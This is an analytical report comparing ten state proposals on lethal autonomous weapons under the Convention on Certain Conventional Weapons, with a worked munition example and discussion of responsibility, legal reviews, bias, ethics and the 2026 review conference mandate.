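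Protocol VI has rules that the other proposals lack. One would require each party to keep its weapons from depending on data that could entrench or worsen social biases, such as those about gender or race. Chile and Mexico cite a UN expert's concern about one such failure, in which a system misjudges whether a disabled person's assistive device makes that person a threat. The rule seems too strict as drafted, because almost any data about people can amplify some bias. The Roadmap's sponsors had only recognised a need to address these risks.

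Parties to Protocol VI would also have to ensure that weapons cause no lasting environmental damage. They would have to set up rules to register, track and analyse autonomous weapons, so that investigators could trace responsibility through the chain of command and back to the developers and manufacturers. The parties would meet and report on compliance every year, but the draft does not provide for inspections.

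### Binding rules and national discretion

Chile and Mexico argued that separate national measures would produce a patchwork, and that states need an international benchmark to make their measures compatible. The Signpost Paper and the Roadmap accepted voluntary measures, such as sharing national policies, as a complement to international rules but not a replacement.

The six states behind the Principles and Good Practices intended to apply them "as appropriate" within their own national systems. China wanted an international ban on unacceptable weapons but would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable ones, in view of the weapons' characteristics and the complexity of modern battlefields. The seven European states fall in between: they proposed a detailed common list of conditions that each state would implement nationally.

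The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022), the IHL Document, proposes a manual modelled on texts such as the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. Where states could not agree, the manual could collect their different practices, as long as each was designed to comply with IHL. The manual would therefore be easier to finish than a treaty, but less useful for settling a dispute. But a treaty adopted as a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it.

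### Whether all ten proposals share the basic ban

Anand and Puscas report that "all" the proposals agree that states must not develop or use weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The 2022 edition found this agreement in five of the six proposals, the exception being the United Kingdom's IHL Document. The 2023 edition includes that document, although its text doesn't support the change. The United Kingdom described certain uses as unlawful, such as deploying an autonomous system without regard to the requirements of distinction. It also suggested that the manual assess which characteristics are incompatible with IHL, but it did not state that weapons with those characteristics are prohibited.

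China's paper doesn't contain the rule either. China wanted countries to ensure that their weapons comply with IHL, but its ban covers only weapons with the five characteristics. Anand and Puscas found that Russia refers only to prohibitions on use, which can't support a shared rule against development. Protocol VI applies the rule only to weapons that also lack human control. That leaves six proposals in clear agreement, including the Outline if Anand and Puscas's summary of it is accurate.

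The word "all" in the finding is roughly accurate for the states, though not for their papers. As Finland and six other states pointed out, the final declaration of the CCW's 2021 review conference, adopted by consensus, already acknowledged that states should not develop or use such weapons. The United Kingdom also sponsored the Principles and Good Practices, which repeats the ban on use.

### Whether seven proposals call for new law

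Anand and Puscas also list seven proposals as calling for new law, "including in the form of a legally binding instrument". The Elements, the Roadmap and Protocol VI clearly do. China suggested a legal instrument, but only for unacceptable weapons. The Signpost Paper calls for "multilaterally agreed rules, limits and other measures" but never mentions a treaty. It belongs on the list only if new international rules count as new law whatever their form.

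The other two proposals, the Outline and the Group Working Paper, don't belong in that group. Anand and Puscas's summary describes the Outline as a framework of measures and policies for states to implement nationally. In the Group Working Paper, the seven European states asked parties to "commit" to outlawing some weapons and regulating others, and to implement this nationally. They described weapons that cannot comply with IHL as "de facto prohibited", which suggests that they saw the ban as following from existing law. The Group Working Paper neither asks for a treaty nor rules one out.

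The Outline and the Group Working Paper are the only proposals from the European group. Without them, only the Signpost group and China call for new law, and China does so only for a narrow class of weapons.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has argued most plainly against new law. In 2021 it called existing legal regulation sufficient because the restrictions in IHL apply to all weapons without exception. The Russian Federation (2024) repeated that IHL does not need to be adapted to LAWS. On this view, a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful to use, so a treaty repeating this would add nothing.

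Chile and Mexico replied that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution date from a time when humans made the value judgements at the moment of applying force. They added that IHL traditionally focuses on a weapon's use, while autonomy also requires rules for the rest of its life cycle. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) offers a second reply, treating the dispute over whether IHL is adequate as evidence of dangerous confusion. The report, which is the clinic's edition of one that Human Rights Watch issued in 2021, cites an ICRC warning that some states may develop and use weapons that others consider incompatible with IHL. According to Human Rights Watch, Austria made a similar point when it called for clear binding rules to avoid legal ambiguity.

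Russia's argument is sound against a treaty that only bans weapons incapable of lawful use. Very few weapons fit that description, since even a crude autonomous weapon might be lawful against a warship on an empty sea, and the law on those few is already clear. But the argument doesn't apply to limits on duration and area or a duty to keep a means of deactivation, because IHL contains no such specific rules for autonomous weapons. The replies to Russia also have a weakness, because states that disagree about IHL could carry the same disagreement into a treaty through words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient".

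### A worked example

Suppose a crew, acting on orders, launches a munition that searches an assigned area for radar emissions and dives on the source. Nobody specifies which radar to attack, but the crew can call the munition off until it strikes. Its warhead can kill the people operating the radar. In tests it reliably recognised military radars, and its software does not learn after launch.

None of the ten proposals discusses this case. The results in the table come from this report's analysis of the proposals' wording, not from positions the sponsors have stated.

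| Proposal | In scope? | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost Paper | Yes | Regulated | The crew has some control; limits on target, area and time would apply |
| Elements | Yes | Strictly regulated | The operator must supervise constantly and be certain of target identification |
| Roadmap | Yes | Not on the ban list, but apparently unusable | It treats such weapons as outside meaningful human control, which it requires for every autonomous weapon |
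| Protocol VI | Yes | Regulated | The power to abort is part of meaningful human control; registration would apply |
| Outline, Group Working Paper | Yes | Regulated | The munition is inside a chain of command; limits of time and place would apply |
| Principles and Good Practices | Yes | Existing IHL and voluntary measures | The operator identifies no specific target, which is the case the sponsors considered most relevant |
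| IHL Document | Yes | Guidance only | A manual would create no new rule |
| China Working Paper | Yes | "Acceptable"; regulated nationally | Humans can stop it, it is not indiscriminate and it does not learn |
| Russia Working Paper | No | Untouched, apart from existing IHL | The definition excludes ordnance |

The Roadmap's result depends on its statement that a lethal weapon is "by definition" outside meaningful human control if "the system" does not identify its targets before activation. The Roadmap probably omits the word "operator" by mistake, since the matching passage in the Principles and Good Practices refers to "the system operator". The statement also fits poorly with the Roadmap's own account of control, which includes the ability to abort. Protocol VI does not include the statement.

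No proposal would ban this munition, even though it chooses its own target, which is what most of the debate is about. If the crew could not call it off, the Elements would probably ban it as a weapon that humans cannot control, while the European papers might still allow it under their exception on deactivation. It would fall between China's two categories, and Russia's definition would still exclude it.

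### The review conference of November 2026

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the dispute over legal form became a dispute over the GGE's next mandate. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged states to support a mandate to negotiate a protocol based on the GGE's elements. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a protocol, as Løvold reported. The mandate no longer included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

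The mandates of 2021 and 2022 had already used "elaborate" for "possible measures". The group now has to work on an instrument itself rather than on elements of one, which is a real but small step. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the loss of "negotiate", because without those words an instrument could consist entirely of good practices, even though the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

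Løvold holds Russia and the United States responsible for blocking legal rules, which is consistent with their earlier positions. In 2024 Russia wanted the GGE to keep a "discussion mandate" and decide by consensus, and it called moving the issue to any other forum, including the UN, counterproductive. The United States argued for non-binding instruments in July 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will. The states that favour a treaty did not get a mandate to negotiate one, but the agreed wording does not exclude a binding protocol.

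The GGE's meetings in 2027 will have to settle whether the instrument is binding and whether it contains any bans.

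## International law, responsibility, weapon reviews, risk and ethics

Any future instrument, whatever its legal form, will build on IHL. All ten proposals accept, explicitly or implicitly, that IHL applies in full to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about how well it works when a machine picks the target.

### The rules on attacks

Distinction limits attacks to military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all practicable steps to spare civilians.

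Chile and Mexico argued that these rules presuppose a human judging at the moment force is used. They also questioned whether autonomous weapons could comply at all, given the uncertainties of war. The United Kingdom answered that the duty of precaution falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They may use an autonomous system to help them fulfil the duty, but they cannot hand it over to the system.

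The United Kingdom is right about who bears the duty, but its answer doesn't deal with timing. Suppose a commander sends a weapon against a convoy that should pass in two hours, and refugees join the road in the meantime. The older Elements text, as Anand and Puscas summarise it, restates the rule that attackers should cancel an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If the weapon is out of contact, the change doesn't become apparent to anyone, and a state could argue that nobody broke the rule. The Principles and Good Practices makes this defence easier, because its standard for commanders is a good-faith judgement based on the information available at the time.

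The two sides are closer than they seem. The United Kingdom wrote that proportionality needs a qualitative, subjective and strategic appreciation of the military advantage, which sounds like a human judgement. They still disagree about how long before impact a person can make that judgement.

UNIDIR has since produced a field manual similar to the one the United Kingdom wanted. UNODA lists a March 2026 event introducing the manual, which has scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, and questions to guide states' legal analysis.

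### Human rights and criminal law

Of the ten proposals, only the Roadmap and the Elements expressly mention human rights law, and only the Roadmap mentions international criminal law. Anand and Puscas call this an area of divergence, but they report no proposal that denies that either body of law applies. In the 2022 edition, the Roadmap and the Elements each mentioned both bodies of law, but the newer Elements text that replaced the older one does not mention international criminal law.

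The omission matters because human rights law also governs police and border forces outside armed conflict, where IHL does not apply and the rules on killing are much stricter. International criminal law is the basis for trying a commander for a war crime.

Human Rights Watch reported a late narrowing to IHL, but the chair's summary of the GGE's 2026 report, in the United Nations transcript, still describes human control as a way to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase could include human rights law, which most states accept still applies in wartime.

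### Who is responsible

The ten proposals agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Nine appear in the 2023 edition's section on responsibility, although that edition gives an outdated count of five. The tenth, the British paper, makes the same point about precaution.

The agreement is also easy to reach, since no one has proposed holding a weapon itself responsible. Deciding which people are responsible for which acts is harder. Suppose a weapon's software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and the weapon attacks it. The Principles and Good Practices and the Roadmap both restate the rule that a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so the state would be responsible if the attack was unlawful. But the commander may have had no reason to expect the error, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The engineer who chose the training data may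 never have heard of the operation.

The proposals differ on how far back responsibility reaches and on how to enforce it:

| Proposal | Stage emphasised | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and Good Practices | Use | Incident reports; national laws for holding personnel accountable |
| Roadmap | Use | None reported |
| Elements | Deployment and use | Investigation, prosecution and punishment |
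| Outline, Group Working Paper | Whole life cycle | After-action review, investigation, discipline and prosecution |
| Protocol VI | Use, development and manufacture | Registration, tracking and analysis |
| Russia Working Paper | Use | Legal training and advice for commanders |

The older Elements text had the most extensive provisions on responsibility, which applied from the setting of military objectives through research, design and manufacture. It would also have banned weapons that make it impossible to attribute responsibility to states and individuals. Anand and Puscas report no such ban in the newer text.

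Russia placed responsibility on the person who operates the system, does the "programming" and gives the order to use it. This fits awkwardly with Russia's own definition, which covers only systems that work without any operator involvement. "Programming" could include writing the software, but Russia added that responsibility rests with the relevant officer, so the term probably means setting up the mission.

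After-action review would help in the school bus case because investigators could check what the system detected. However, the Group Working Paper requires this review "unless technically or operationally not feasible", and a munition that explodes on its target destroys any records it has not transmitted. Registration under Protocol VI would show who built and fielded the weapon, but not why it selected the bus as a target.

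The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS assigns responsibility to states, parties to conflict and individuals, and calls for it to be considered across a weapon's entire life cycle. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the statement that accountability cannot pass to machines, but argued that accountability is meaningful only if humans have meaningful control. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 makes this link less strongly, stressing the role of humans in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability".

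The report adopted in September 2026 includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the chair. But if Human Rights Watch is right that the references to design, development and traceability were removed, the report is of little use for holding a manufacturer responsible.

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review and does not have to publish the result.

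The proposals disagree about where the duty comes from. The Signpost Paper, the Outline, Russia and the United Kingdom refer to Additional Protocol I, while the Elements and the Roadmap refer to international law in general. The Principles and Good Practices cites international law and the GGE's own agreed language, probably because the United States never ratified the protocol. (The 2023 edition introduces a small error here, citing Guiding Principle "I" where the 2022 edition correctly has "(e)".)

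Most of the proposals rely on weapon reviews. The Group Working Paper makes them one of the conditions for developing a weapon. Russia also supports them and adds legal review of draft combat documents, which covers planned operations rather than weapons. The Signpost Paper's 23 sponsors consider them important but insufficient.

Anand and Puscas do not report the sponsors' reasons, but there are good ones. Two states can interpret IHL differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A review also applies only existing law, so it cannot add limits that the law lacks. Protocol VI would address part of the first problem through transparency about national procedures.

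The United Kingdom asked whether machine learning makes a new review and authorisation necessary. For example, a state might approve a munition after tests show that it recognises tanks reliably. If the munition keeps learning in the field, it might later classify some tractors as tanks too. The approval would still stand, but it would be based on tests of software that has since changed. Reviewing a constantly learning system after every adjustment would be unworkable, so a state would have to freeze the software before deployment or decide how much change requires a new review.

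States were still arguing about weapon reviews in the GGE's final session. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico supported the draft paragraph on reviews but shared the concern of Belgium and others about the word "substantial". The word probably described the modifications that require a new review, in which case each state could decide for itself whether retraining had changed a weapon enough to need one.

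The legal weight of these checks was also disputed. At the January 2026 consultation that Acheson describes, a few participants objected that the draft recommended legal reviews, testing and training rather than requiring them. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the GGE to delete a phrase presenting the draft's risk measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, because the campaign wanted the text to become a binding instrument.

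### Risk and bias

Anand and Puscas found the proposals very similar on risk. Common worries are that terrorists will acquire these weapons, that an enemy will hack them or feed them false data, and that they will hit unintended targets. The safeguards include testing, cyber security and mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. The Principles and Good Practices adds measures against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Russia, which opposes new law on autonomous weapons, called for an international legal regime on information security.

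Chile and Mexico doubted that safeguards are enough, because some of the risks are built into the weapons. They described prohibitions as a way to avoid risk and regulations as a way to prevent or mitigate it. Their doubt is reasonable for some failures. A self-destruct timer, for example, limits the harm from a lost weapon but doesn't help if the weapon misidentifies its target before the timer runs out. Still, every weapon has some built-in risk, and Chile and Mexico accepted regulation for many weapons. Their argument supports banning the least predictable systems but doesn't show that safeguards are useless for the rest.

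The United Kingdom asked how best to calculate risk in the first place. Anand and Puscas report no method from any proposal.

Bias in the software became a separate subject in the later drafts. Under the December 2025 text, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible" unintended bias, including bias in data sets. Automation bias is a separate item. Acheson reports that the chair had removed a reference to AI models so that the measure would not be limited to them. Some observers wanted a stronger link to the rule of distinction. This would be useful because a system that tends to mistake men of one ethnic group for fighters endangers civilians whom IHL protects.

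In September, Mexico and other delegations wanted the text to mention realistic simulations. Mexico argued that realistic test conditions are necessary because of possible algorithmic bias and the systems' cognitive limitations. When presenting the adopted report, the chair described "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" across a weapon's life cycle but did not mention bias or legal reviews.

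### Ethics

The Signpost Paper, the Elements and the Roadmap connect ethics with human dignity. The Elements and the Roadmap also aim to preserve human agency, meaning people's role in decisions to use force. The dignity objection is that when a machine kills a person for matching a sensor pattern, no one has considered whether that person should die. This objection applies even when the machine finds the right target, so better accuracy does not resolve it.

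The United Kingdom wanted an applied approach to ethics. It warned that the "ethics issue" could otherwise become an "intangible catch-all" that fits into neither law nor practice. It proposed best-practice guidelines on research methods and command accountability.

The warning is partly justified. Soldiers also die in artillery barrages and minefields without anyone having considered them individually, so dignity alone does not distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. But guidelines on research methods would not answer the dignity objection, which is about the killing itself.

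An engineer could apply a rule about targets far more easily than a general appeal to dignity. The ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It also wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, rather than a bridge that an army is using.

The other proposals say less about ethics. The Principles and Good Practices and the Roadmap both support independent ethics reviews. China wanted the international community to formulate ethical norms, but also to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which could produce standards that vary by place. The 2023 edition still counts two proposals that put ethics in a preamble, although it describes the Group Working Paper as doing so too.

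### Peaceful uses and claimed benefits

Nobody objects to protecting civilian AI. Four proposals protect it expressly, and others refer to the Guiding Principles, which already include this protection. The Roadmap adds a right to access the technology "without discrimination", perhaps because its sponsors feared export controls.

The claimed benefits of autonomous weapons are more contentious. Russia suggested using them to destroy military objects, guard nuclear plants and dams, eliminate terrorist groups and protect civilians. It argued that they could make fewer errors than human operators and are "immune to prejudice or fear". In September 2026, Russia's delegate again told the CCW that such weapons have big advantages for IHL.

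Protocol VI's rule against biased data assumes that a system can act with prejudice, because it can reproduce patterns in its training data even though it feels no hatred. Russia expects autonomous weapons to reduce intentional strikes on civilians. That might hold where a soldier would otherwise panic or take revenge, but a commander who intends to kill civilians could use such a weapon without the risk that a soldier would refuse the order.

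Russia said autonomy could reduce the harmful effects of human factors, including the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". But a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd also acts on such attitudes, and the Roadmap's sponsors wanted to keep moral judgement in decisions about force.

Russia's claim about accuracy is more plausible, since better guidance can spare civilians. But a human can still select the target of a precisely guided weapon, so the claim is not an argument for autonomy in choosing targets.

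China made a weaker claim. The advantages it listed are military, and its statement that military AI *should* reduce casualties is a standard for using the technology rather than evidence that it does so. Anand and Puscas report no data from either state.

A different choice of documents would have changed this theme. The United States submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies to the GGE in 2018, but the comparison covers only ten proposals from 2021 and 2022. A reader of the 2023 edition could easily conclude that only Russia and China claim such benefits. The Principles and Good Practices, which the United States co-sponsored, mentions measures to improve timing, precision and accuracy, but Anand and Puscas discuss them under risk mitigation.
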